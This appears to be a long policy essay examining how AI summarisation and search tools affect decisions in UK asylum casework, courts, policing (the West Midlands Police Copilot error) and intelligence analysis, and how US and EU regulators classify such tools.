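The Home Office gave the search tool to all asylum caseworkers from July 2025 and the interview summaries from April 2026. An MP asked how it would keep incomplete or inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers. The day after the summaries went live, Alex Norris, then the minister for border security and asylum, replied in *Asylum* (Norris, 2026) that caseworkers can't use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. He mentioned regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, but no screening of the summaries themselves.

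The specialists now check only a sample of the summaries. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, compiles the results from ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and freedom of information responses. EIN, an immigration law network, reports in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* that specialists failed 22% of the 203 summaries they checked between April and July. In a second review, 30 of 56 summaries failed.

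Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, gives the counts behind the 22%. Of 203 summaries, specialists passed 139, failed 45 and presumably flagged the other 19 for another look. If the second review is more reliable, 30 summaries, or about 15%, were unfit for use. With a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be about 10% to 20%.

Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the marking changed. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. The Home Office, quoted by Illingworth, says a summary now fails if specialists think it is no use for getting oriented in a case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail a summary by itself.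 An accurate summary that leaves out an episode of torture could therefore pass, unless the specialist decided the omission made it useless. Stanford's check on its clinical summaries had a similar weakness.

Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked 0.3% of summaries. This assumes about 70,000 summaries, one for every case the Home Office handled in those months, and the department hasn't published the real number. If there were only 10,000, it would be 2%. A random sample of 203 is enough to show roughly how often the tool fails, whichever total is right. But sampling protects very few applicants, because nobody checked the other summaries before a caseworker used them.

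The search tool gets even less scrutiny. In April, Norris said specialists were still testing it, but EIN reports that by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

Caseworkers can report faulty summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If there were 10,000 summaries and 15% were unfit, caseworkers reported fewer than one in 200 of the unfit ones. Illingworth rightly warns that people under-report through voluntary channels. A caseworker who spots an error might ignore the summary and work from the transcript.

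### An aid to reading or a replacement for it?

The Home Office has a reasonable case. If caseworkers read everything, a summary only acts as an outline at the front of a long document, which can help people read faster and miss less. Pilot users said the summaries refreshed their memory of a case. The barristers who wrote the legal opinion accept that reducing the mental effort of reading long transcripts could improve decisions, and that there is no legal problem if the caseworker considers the whole source. They also don't think caseworkers are handing over the decision to a machine.

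The barristers object that the law requires the caseworker personally to consider everything relevant. They cite an appeal judgment, *Karanakaran*, in which the judge said that "everything capable of having a bearing has to be given the weight" it deserves. Both tools write new text instead of pointing to passages in the source, so they select and rephrase the facts that the caseworker must weigh. A caseworker who relies on a summary that leaves out a relevant fact hasn't considered that fact, and in the barristers' view it isn't enough for the software to have processed it. If the summary contains an error, the decision may also be unlawful because it depends on a mistake of fact.

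Suppose an applicant says that the police held her for "two or three days, I can't be sure, there was no window". The summary gives this as three days, but her medical record shows that a doctor treated her after two. A caseworker who has read the summary but not the transcript sees a contradiction that she never made, and may start to doubt the rest of her account. The barristers cite research showing that language models handle ambiguity and implied meaning poorly, and both matter in an interview about persecution.

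They also see a tension in the Home Office's position, because it is unclear how caseworkers can save time if they must still read the whole transcript. The 23-minute saving is in time spent reviewing transcripts, so caseworkers are spending less time reading them.

Caseworkers may all still be reading the transcript, only faster. For a 50-page interview, 49 minutes is about a page a minute, which is quick but possible for someone who already knows the outline of the story. But the average would be the same if 32% of caseworkers didn't open the transcript and the rest still took 72 minutes. Caseworkers who spend a third less time reading may miss a few details, but those who skip the transcript miss whatever the summary omits.

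When the barristers wrote in February 2026, they could find no clear guidance telling caseworkers to read all the source material. The minister has since told Parliament that caseworkers must do this. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for MPs, Alsherif and Deen (2026) write that caseworkers don't have to verify the AI's output against the source. Both statements can be true, because an official can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary. They may also read it less critically if they already know from the summary what the claim is about.

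The pilot summaries had no references to the transcript, which makes it harder to compare the two. The designers left references out to keep the system simple, and some caseworkers complained that they saved little time as a result. The omission also fits badly with how the Home Office has described its tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who told the magazine WIRED that the tools only help caseworkers in "navigating interview records and policy information", but a summary without page numbers isn't much help with that.

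The barristers suggest a tool that would label the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which the applicant describes torture, and leave the caseworker to read them. Such an index could still miss a paragraph, but it couldn't change "two or three days" to "three".

The barristers assume that the search tool also gives no references, which is probably wrong. Pilot users said it supplied enough information and references for 82% of their queries, and the Home Office says caseworkers have to open the full country note before deciding.

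### What applicants are told

The Home Office doesn't tell applicants that it has used AI on their claims. It explained in a freedom of information response that the summary is an additional aid and that caseworkers still have to review the full transcript.

The barristers think this is probably unlawful. They argue that fairness at common law entitles applicants to know about the tools and see their output, because the consequences of a mistake are so serious. They also cite data protection law, which gives people rights to accurate personal data, to a copy of it and to the correction of errors. They can't see how the exemption for immigration control would apply to an interview summary. A campaigning organisation paid for their opinion, and a court could disagree.

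A recent disability benefit ruling offers a partial parallel. In *YC v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)*, Johnston (2026) held that a tribunal had acted unfairly by doing its own research without letting the claimant comment on the result. The result was wrong, and the tribunal had used it to judge the claimant's credibility. The published summary of the ruling doesn't mention AI. An undisclosed and inaccurate interview summary could do the same damage, but only if it influenced the caseworker's findings. The Home Office could reply that the applicant already has the transcript, and that nobody expects officials to disclose their own rough notes.

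There is also a practical reason to show applicants the summary. They know the facts better than anybody, so they are well placed to notice an omission, as the physicians in Stanford's discharge pilot were with their own patients. This check would be inexpensive, though it would take time and some applicants would need a translation.

### Judges and their bundles

The official guidance for judges in England and Wales allows them to use AI summaries as long as they also read the underlying documents. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* describes training for immigration judges on a restricted version of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. These judges hear appeals from refused asylum seekers and had a backlog of 104,400 such appeals.

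The training encourages judges to use the tool for case outlines, indexes and summaries of the evidence bundle (the documents the parties submit), and timelines of events. The tool can also list the issues in dispute and copy them into a template for the decision. Judges may not use it for analysis and remain solely responsible for their rulings. The courts service says the tool doesn't help weigh evidence or arguments.

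A list of disputed issues goes further than an index, which is close to pure retrieval. Whoever writes the list decides what the judge has to resolve, and if the tool omits an issue, the judge may write a careful decision that doesn't address it. In the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, producing such a list is information analysis, the stage before choosing an outcome.

At a hearing, lawyers for both sides can point out a document that the judge has overlooked, a safeguard that caseworkers lack. The barristers say this makes summaries more acceptable in court. The safeguard is weaker when an appellant has no lawyer. If the Home Office's tool drops an awkward detail from the interview, a second language model summarising the appeal bundle might also drop it for the same reason.

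Judges may also ask the tool to identify evidence or arguments that a draft decision doesn't address. This seems a better use, since a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. But language models often missed omissions in Fox and colleagues' tests, so a judge shouldn't treat a clean review as proof that nothing is missing.

In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, each withdrew a ruling after lawyers pointed out errors in it. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley, who published them that October, both judges said that a member of staff had used generative AI and that the ruling had gone out before the normal review. In New Jersey an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and in Mississippi a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order by drawing together information from the case file.

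The clerk's task was close to the summarising that British guidance allows. Lawyers caught the errors because some, such as made-up quotations, were visible in the published text. If the AI had instead left out one side's best argument, the ruling would have looked normal, and only that side would have had reason to complain.

### How to tell that a summary has become the decision

It would help to have evidence on how long officials spend reading the source, whether errors in summaries reappear in decisions, and what happens on appeal.

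The barristers want software that makes caseworkers view the source material and keeps a record of each step. Such a log could show which pages of a transcript the caseworker opened and for how long, and so whether the 23 minutes came from faster reading or from skipping. It wouldn't prove that anyone read carefully, since people can leave a document open while they do something else.

Sometimes a decision shows that nobody opened the source. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* describes the claim of a Moroccan woman who said she had fled a violent husband with her child. The Home Office refused it, citing a July 2021 country note as evidence that Morocco could protect women like her. The judge found that the note didn't exist, so the official who relied on it can't have read it. Bot Mutiny reports that the judge called the note "AI hallucinated", but it isn't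 clear whether either asylum tool produced it.

A high rate of agreement between summaries and decisions doesn't show that caseworkers rely on the summaries, because a careful caseworker will usually agree with an accurate one. Cases where the summary is wrong are more useful. If caseworkers rely on the transcript, their decisions in these cases should mention facts that the summary left out and avoid repeating its mistakes.

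The Home Office may already have the material for this test. Its specialists failed 30 summaries at the second review. If caseworkers used those summaries before anyone corrected them, somebody could read the 30 decision letters and count how many repeat the error. If none did, the true rate of repeated errors would probably be below 10%, the usual upper limit for zero events in 30 cases. If ten or fifteen did, it would be hard to defend the claim that the tool is only an aid. This would take a few days and give the first estimate from real decisions of how often officials catch a summariser's errors.

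Appeals matter most to applicants but give the slowest and noisiest evidence. An appeal can succeed because of new evidence or changed conditions in the applicant's country, as well as because the caseworker made a mistake. Some refused applicants never appeal, and nobody appeals against a wrongful grant. If 45% of appeals succeeded without summaries and 50% with them, researchers would need about 1,560 appeals in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The pilot logged only 334 cases with summaries, and far fewer would have reached a tribunal.

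The rollout has made such a comparison harder, because every caseworker now has the summaries. Withholding them from a random tenth of claims would restore a comparison group. Without one, national statistics are open to many interpretations. EIN reports an Open Rights Group analysis which found that caseworkers made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. Bot Mutiny cites figures showing that the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June, while appeals rose sharply. Staffing, policy and the number of new claims could account for all of these changes.

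The borders inspector, an independent watchdog, is deciding what to inspect next year and has asked Open Rights Group for more information. An inspection may have to cover a different tool from the one the specialists sampled. Open Rights Group says both tools run on GPT-4o, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and OpenAI told WIRED it will retire GPT-4 in January. A newer model may well leave out less, but the Home Office will need to measure the new model's errors again. This time it could let caseworkers see some of the faulty summaries, with a specialist ready to step in before they decide.

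## Summaries and lookups in intelligence analysis

An asylum caseworker can check a summary against the interview transcript, but a minister usually can't check an intelligence assessment in this way, because the reports behind it are secret and agencies don't reveal their sources to most of their readers. The minister has to rely on the words that show how sure the analysts are and who disagrees with them. US officials left out many of those words in 2002 when they condensed an estimate of Iraq's weapons. AI tools have now started to do some of this condensing, and there is very little evidence on how this affects decisions.

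### How analysts express doubt

US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for their writing. Congress called for such standards in 2004, after the intelligence errors over Iraq, and the current version dates from 2015. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain why they are uncertain, separate reported facts from their own assumptions and consider alternative explanations. The directive also defines words for probability.

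| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability because it describes the evidence behind a judgment. An analyst may think an attack very likely but have low confidence in that judgment, for instance because it depends on one new informant. The directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, since readers confuse the two. A summariser that merges sentences to save space can easily combine them again.

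Dropping a "likely" from a summary matters more when another judgment depends on it. Suppose analysts think it is likely, at 70%, that an armed group has obtained a missile, and that there is a 70% chance the group would fire it if it had one. The chance that the group has a missile and will fire it is 49%, a "roughly even chance". If a summary states as fact that the group has the missile, the reader will put the chance of an attack at 70%.

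### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, senators asked the intelligence agencies for an assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes before Congress voted on whether to authorise war. The agencies took about three weeks to produce a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. It was more than 90 pages long and opened with about five pages of key judgments. A few days later, the CIA published an unclassified version as a white paper.

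The Senate's intelligence committee compared the versions in its 2004 *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* and found differences.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes as a whole | "We judge that" Iraq has continued them | Iraq has continued them |
| Chemical weapons | Analysts had little specific information, but thought Iraq probably had at least 100 tonnes | Iraq probably had a few hundred tonnes |
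| Drones | The US Air Force's intelligence chief doubted that Iraq was building them mainly to spread chemical or biological agents | No mention of this doubt |
| Aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium | The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed | "Some" specialists disagreed |
| Confidence | High, moderate or low for selected judgments | No levels given |

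The white paper kept a version of the disagreement over the tubes but left out that the doubters included the department with the government's experts on uranium enrichment. The committee concluded that the agencies had misrepresented their judgments to the public by removing the caveats. It also criticised them for adding to one key judgment a phrase about a possible biological attack on the United States.

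People with access to the classified version could also miss doubts. The estimate described reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The State Department's intelligence bureau called these claims "highly dubious", but its comment appeared about 60 pages later, in an annex. The key judgments mentioned neither the claim nor the doubt. President Bush used the uranium claim in a speech to Congress in January 2003, citing the British government. That July, a White House official told reporters that neither the president nor the national security adviser had read the whole estimate. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past the summary.

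The 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq didn't recommend war. American analysts by convention assess a situation and leave the choice to elected officials. Tools that retrieve and summarise seem safe because they divide the work in the same way. But a senator who had read only that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons had much less left to decide than one who knew how little direct evidence the agencies had.

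Reading the full text would not have revealed the truth. The Senate committee found that most of the main key judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. It also described a "layering" effect, in which analysts built new assessments on older ones without carrying over their uncertainty, as in the missile example. Even the State Department's bureau, which doubted the nuclear case, did not dissent from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The condensed versions therefore made readers more confident in conclusions that were already wrong.

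People did all this under time pressure, and they are the fair comparison for an AI summariser. A tool that kept every dissent would have improved on the white paper, but it would still have repeated the error about the stockpiles.

### A football match that never took place

The best-documented case of an AI lookup going wrong in an intelligence assessment involves West Midlands Police, an English force. In autumn 2025, it had to plan for a match in Birmingham on 6 November between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The city council's safety advisory group, a panel that includes the police and other public bodies, would advise on whether away fans could attend.

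*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) describes what happened next. It is a letter to the home secretary from Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, the official who assesses police forces in England and Wales. The letter gives preliminary views based on about 200 documents and 20 interviews.

On 1 October, an officer held a video call with Dutch police about violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. Nobody recorded the call. The officer wrote an email from his handwritten notes and then threw the notes away, so Cooke couldn't establish what the Dutch police had said or how the officer had understood it. Six days later a commander briefed the advisory group in person, and Cooke found that briefing broadly accurate.

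The group's chair then asked for a clearer reason to exclude away fans, according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of an inquiry by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee. A senior officer replied on 10 October in a letter containing several false or exaggerated statements about Amsterdam. On 16 October the police briefed the group again in person, without repeating those statements, and the group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's fans no tickets.

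The prime minister called this the wrong decision. The group agreed to meet again on 24 October for what its chair described as a completely fresh look, and asked the police to put their evidence in writing. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the resulting report.

| What the police wrote | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham, on 9 November 2023 | No such match took place |
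| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch police gave a figure of 1,200 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The police had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Fans had targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
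| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

The figure of 5,000 shows how errors can arise when nobody can check a number against a record. Dutch police told the inspectors they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. The chief constable later described the figure to MPs as a "professional assumption".

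The chief constable also gave MPs two wrong explanations for the invented match. In December he said it came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January 2026 he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Another person at the force told the inspectors that it came from a search with Microsoft Copilot. The chief constable then wrote to correct his evidence. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not known about Copilot when he testified, but criticised him for not finding out. The committee had also seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

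### What the AI error did and did not cause

The invented match can't have caused the 16 October decision, because it first appeared in the report for the 24 October meeting. By then Maccabi had announced that it would not take tickets, so the second meeting could change little in practice.

The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam, like the match, began with a Copilot query. It says that some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. The oral briefing on 16 October, the day the group advised against allowing away fans, left out the letter's errors, but Cooke thinks the commanders must have had them in mind when they settled on their recommendation. AI therefore probably contributed to the ban, though nobody has shown how much.

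The official accounts don't fully agree on this. Cooke attributes only the invented match to Copilot. The IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, says the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the ban, but the group had reached its decision eight days earlier.

Cooke puts much of the blame on confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence that fits what they already believe. Seven of the eight inaccuracies overstated either the disorder in Amsterdam or the Maccabi fans' responsibility for it. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the recommendation, and thought the force's unbalanced public statements were careless rather than deliberate.

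Confirmation bias can turn a tool's random errors into a consistent slant. Suppose an AI search tool makes 20 errors, of which 10 support the user's existing view and 10 contradict it. A user who checks surprising results more carefully might catch 8 of the contradictory errors and only 2 of the supportive ones. The report would then contain 10 errors, 8 of which support the user's view, even though the tool's errors were evenly split. The share of errors that a user catches (*v* in the inequality that compares summaries with advice) therefore depends on what the user expected to find.

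Without any help from AI, the police also left out intelligence, which they had rated as high-confidence, that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. The Home Affairs Committee found that the force's evidence to the group concentrated on the danger from Maccabi's fans and played down the danger to them. This omission may have mattered more than any of the false statements. Both Cooke and the MPs accept that the risk of disorder was real, but the group got a distorted account of where it came from.

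As far as the published accounts show, the force used Copilot to look things up, and officers made the recommendation. The advisory group's chair asked for a better reason for the recommendation, but the group didn't question the facts behind it, though the Home Affairs Committee points out that the events in Amsterdam were on public record. Readers of secret intelligence couldn't have checked such facts.

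The force's own safeguards also failed. Cooke found that some of the material bypassed the intelligence unit and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The chair had asked for information "capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", which the force could not guarantee without those checks.

### What changed in policing

The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) says the report repeats the finding about Copilot and recommends that chief constables set up strong quality checks on any intelligence product or risk assessment made with AI. New guidance for safety advisory groups should tell members to declare their use of AI and have a person verify the output. West Midlands Police has said it no longer allows AI in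 this kind of intelligence work.

In August, the IOPC told the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member that it was investigating their conduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

A ban on AI searches removes one source of error, but police forces are considering many other uses. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 police tasks that language models could take on within five years, including summarising intelligence reports and body-camera video. Police forces have already begun testing some of these uses. The paper describes 17 risks and gives 42 examples of how they could affect a criminal case.

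Some of these errors are much easier to discover than others. The defence may notice something a tool has added to a witness statement and use it to discredit the witness. But if a tool leaves a fact out of an intelligence summary, the police may never open an investigation, so no defence lawyer will be there to find the mistake. West Midlands Police faced scrutiny because its decision was public and an international row followed.

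### AI in the intelligence agencies

The CIA has, for the first time, produced an intelligence report that no analyst wrote. It also plans to give analysts AI assistants that can draft key judgments. These assistants would go further than Osiris, an earlier CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of unclassified material and answers follow-up questions.

Officials argue first that agencies collect far more than their analysts can read, and that an unread report is as useless to a decision-maker as one that a summary omits. Software can translate and sort foreign reporting in minutes. The CIA also expects its AI assistants to edit drafts and check them against the standards for analytic writing, while people keep the final judgment.

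The plan to check drafts is probably the most promising part. Fox and colleagues found that language models are better at checking notes for omissions if they first list the facts the notes should contain. Dissents in an intelligence estimate should be easier to list than the facts in a doctor-patient conversation, because they are usually labelled passages from named agencies. A tool could list every dissent and confidence level in the body of an estimate and report any missing from the key judgments. Such a check should have caught the missing comment on African uranium in 2002.

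Drafting the key judgments is riskier, because those are the pages busy readers read. A draft may turn a "possible" weapons purchase into a definite one, as the summary did with the aspirin allergy. The sentence will still look tidy, and an analyst short of time may polish it without checking it against the reporting.

Some of the concern in intelligence is about the earlier stage, when analysts are still working out what the question is. A model's first draft makes some explanations look more worth pursuing than others. If it emphasises the most common interpretation, an analyst may never develop the unusual one, so there will be no dissenting view to include or leave out. Junior analysts could also learn less if they get drafts from software instead of arguing over them with a senior colleague.

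Shared tools can also make agreement between analysts less informative. Suppose two analysts work separately on a yes-or-no question that is equally likely to have either answer, and each is right 80% of the time. If they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If both adopt the answer in the same AI draft, which is also right 80% of the time, the chance stays at 80%. A minister who reads that two agencies agree can't tell whether they worked separately or relied on the same draft.

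Agencies could reduce this problem by labelling AI-written passages, keeping the prompts and using more than one model. They could also have analysts write down their own views before they see an AI draft. That would take up some of the time the tool saves, but it would preserve the disagreement that estimates are supposed to record.

### Reports that look complete

There is little public evidence on how well AI writes intelligence reports, but disaster relief is a useful comparison. Aid agencies publish situation reports on what has happened, who needs help and what responders are doing. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 of these with 261 reports that two DeepSeek models wrote from Twitter posts about the same five disasters.

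Kumar first used 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, to identify 15 categories that such reports cover, including casualties, food and sources. Other language models then gave each report 1 point for every category it covered fully, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none. The score is the average, so a report that covered 12 categories fully and two partly would get 13/15, or 0.87.

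On Cyclone Idai, the best version of the AI reports scored 0.827 and the professional reports scored 0.821 when Gemini 3.7 Flash was the judge, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other three judges scored the professional reports higher. When judged on topics alone, the AI reports came close to the professional ones.

The AI reports did much worse on numbers. For the three disasters with the most data, Kumar compared their figures with those in official reports from the same day.

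| | Cyclone Idai | Hurricane Irma | Hurricane Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures that appeared in the AI reports | 11.0% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Official casualty figures that appeared in the AI reports | 33.0% | 52.1% | 12.5% |
| Figures in the AI reports that appeared in that day's posts | 85.4% | 90.1% | 85.8% |

The great majority of the models' figures came from the posts rather than being invented. The official figures were missing because few people had posted them, and a better model couldn't have recovered figures that weren't in its input. Software found only 14% to 20% of the official figures in the day's posts. Even that was an overestimate, because when Kumar checked 25 of the apparent matches by hand, only four referred to the same thing.

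When little intelligence has been collected, a good analyst says so. In the classified estimate of 2002, analysts acknowledged that they had little specific information on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile. A report that fills every heading with whatever was available does not warn readers about such gaps. In all 12 combinations of disaster and judge that Kumar examined, the AI reports were also less likely to give details such as their date and the organisation responsible.

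The scoring system has no category for warnings that a figure was unconfirmed. A language model proposed the categories from the professional reports, and Kumar then edited and approved them. The warnings were left out partly because the model had labelled them inconsistently. This matters for intelligence analysis because an AI report could drop such warnings without directly losing points.

Common automatic quality measures were no better at identifying the more complete reports. BERTScore, which measures how close a text's meaning is to that of a reference text, tended to be lower for more complete reports. A language model's general quality ratings rose with completeness for one disaster and fell for the other two.

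Kumar's results are limited because the models worked from a sample of English-language tweets rather than an intelligence agency's own reporting, one person both approved the categories and checked the judges, and nobody used the reports to make a decision. The study supports the fairly narrow point that a reviewer who checks whether an AI report has the right headings will miss its main weakness.

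### Decisions that nobody has measured

Research on open-source intelligence, which uses public and commercially available information, has the same gap on a larger scale. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found none that tested whether AI assistance led to better decisions. Fourteen studies dealt mainly with collecting information and 12 with analysing it, but only four each with supporting decisions and human review.

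More than 20 of the studies named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured it in an open-source intelligence system, finding a rate of 4% on a private set of tests. If that means one answer in 25 is faulty, and errors are independent, a briefing built from 20 answers would have about a 56% chance of containing at least one error. The system's citations were accurate 96% of the time, but Palmieri and colleagues point out that accurate citations don't guarantee that a report selects and weighs its evidence well.

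Knowledge tests can also give a misleading picture of performance at work. In one study in the survey, GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, while human experts averaged 72%. Another study gave language models an analyst's actual tasks, including sorting 488 articles about threats and drafting reports. No model produced acceptable reports on the hard cases, such as those that required telling apart attackers who use similar methods. Newer models may do better, but showing that would require testing them on an analyst's actual tasks.

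Human review may catch less than agencies hope. In a third study, ten professional threat hunters judged fake threat reports written by a language model to be true as often as they did real ones. Ten people are too few to estimate a rate, but they were specialists reading complete texts. A minister reading a one-paragraph summary of the same report has less information to judge it by.

Palmieri and colleagues recommend that language models collect and sort material while analysts verify it, write the reports and support decisions. This is a sensible precaution and close to what officials say they intend. But it relies on analysts to catch the tool's errors, and the survey found no study that tested whether they do so with an agentic system, one that plans and carries out its own searches.

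## How regulators separate informing from recommending

Intelligence agencies, hospitals and the Home Office all count on a person to catch a summariser's mistakes. Regulators do too, but none of the three regimes below sorts tools simply into those that inform and those that recommend. In the United States, the regulation of medical software depends mainly on whether a doctor can review the reasons for a recommendation. The European Union looks first at the kind of decision a tool assists, and British device regulators look mainly at what the manufacturer says the product is for.

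### United States: can the doctor review the reasons?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some software that supports clinical decisions out of that category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, explains how it applies the exemption. Software has to meet all four criteria:

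1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but a continuous series of readings isn't.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
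4. It lets the professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Giving advice doesn't by itself make software a medical device. Congress exempted software whose advice a professional can check, but the FDA treats recommendations to patients as a device function. The FDA lists patient data summaries among the functions that meet the exemption's third criterion, alongside drug allergy warnings and ranked lists of treatments.

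In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected software to offer several options to meet the third criterion. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that critics thought this made developers invent choices where guidelines pointed to one treatment. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment still fails the criterion, but the FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review, a legal news site, points out that the agency hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

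In one of the FDA's examples, software drafts a summary of a radiologist's written findings for the patient's report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. The radiologist then reviews, revises and finalises the draft. The FDA would not regulate this software unless it also analysed the image itself or drew on information from outside well-understood and accepted sources.

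This example is fairly safe because the reviewer wrote the findings. A radiologist who has just described a small shadow on the lung will probably notice if the draft leaves it out. A doctor summarising a stranger's record is less likely to notice an omission, because they didn't write the record.

The FDA discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion. It says the bias can lead users to follow wrong advice or miss something the software didn't flag, and that it gets worse in urgent situations, when users don't have time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the criterion. For example, the FDA would leave alone a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from a few routine measurements, but would regulate one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

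People under time pressure are likely to check less, but having time doesn't guarantee that they will check. The lawyer in *Farris* spent six hours on an AI draft and still filed invented quotations.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the software's inputs, describing in plain language how it works and how they tested it, and showing what is known and unknown about each patient. In one example, software that suggests treatments for kidney failure reports whether any expected information was missing from the record. A summariser built this way could have warned the doctor in the aspirin example that the heart scan result hadn't arrived.

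That warning covers information missing from the record, not facts the software leaves out of its summary. The FDA wants recommendations to be based on inputs that "do not omit material information", but its guidance doesn't set the same condition for the output.

### European Union: whose decision, and which task?

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules, short of a ban, for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must show that these systems are accurate and that people can oversee them. A system can be classed as high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an independent safety assessment, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including policing, asylum and the courts.

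For the courts, the European Union (2024) listed systems that help judges to research and interpret the facts and the law, and to apply one to the other. A research tool for judges is therefore on the high-risk list even though the judge makes the decision. Article 6(3) then allows exemptions for listed systems that don't pose a significant risk. The system must not profile people, and it must do at least one of the following:

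- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that a person will make.

The last of these is close to the usual argument for retrieval-style tools. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrow it considerably. The Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a listed system, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't avoid the category by adding a person. The person's role matters only as evidence that the software's task is procedural or preparatory.

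The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives draft examples for courts.

| What the software does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a hearing | Not on the Annex III list |
| Also summarises or selects the key arguments from the transcript | May be on the list |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence and points to passages in it | Not on the list |
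| Searches published case law and summarises decisions and search results | On the list, but exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts it doesn't address | On the list, but exempt as an improvement to completed work |
| Reads the facts of a case, finds relevant precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Drafts the judgment | High-risk |

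The more closely a tool deals with the facts of one case, the more likely it is to be high-risk. This makes sense in theory, because a summary written for a single decision can function as a recommendation more easily than a general summary used for many.

The Commission's classifications of case law summaries and timeline reconstruction look too generous. Summaries of published case law are much of what commercial legal research tools produce, and the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested hallucinated on at least 17% of the questions. The Commission assumes that software can reconstruct a timeline without evaluating the evidence. But to build one for the asylum seeker who was held for "two or three days", the software would have to choose a number or show the conflict with her medical record.

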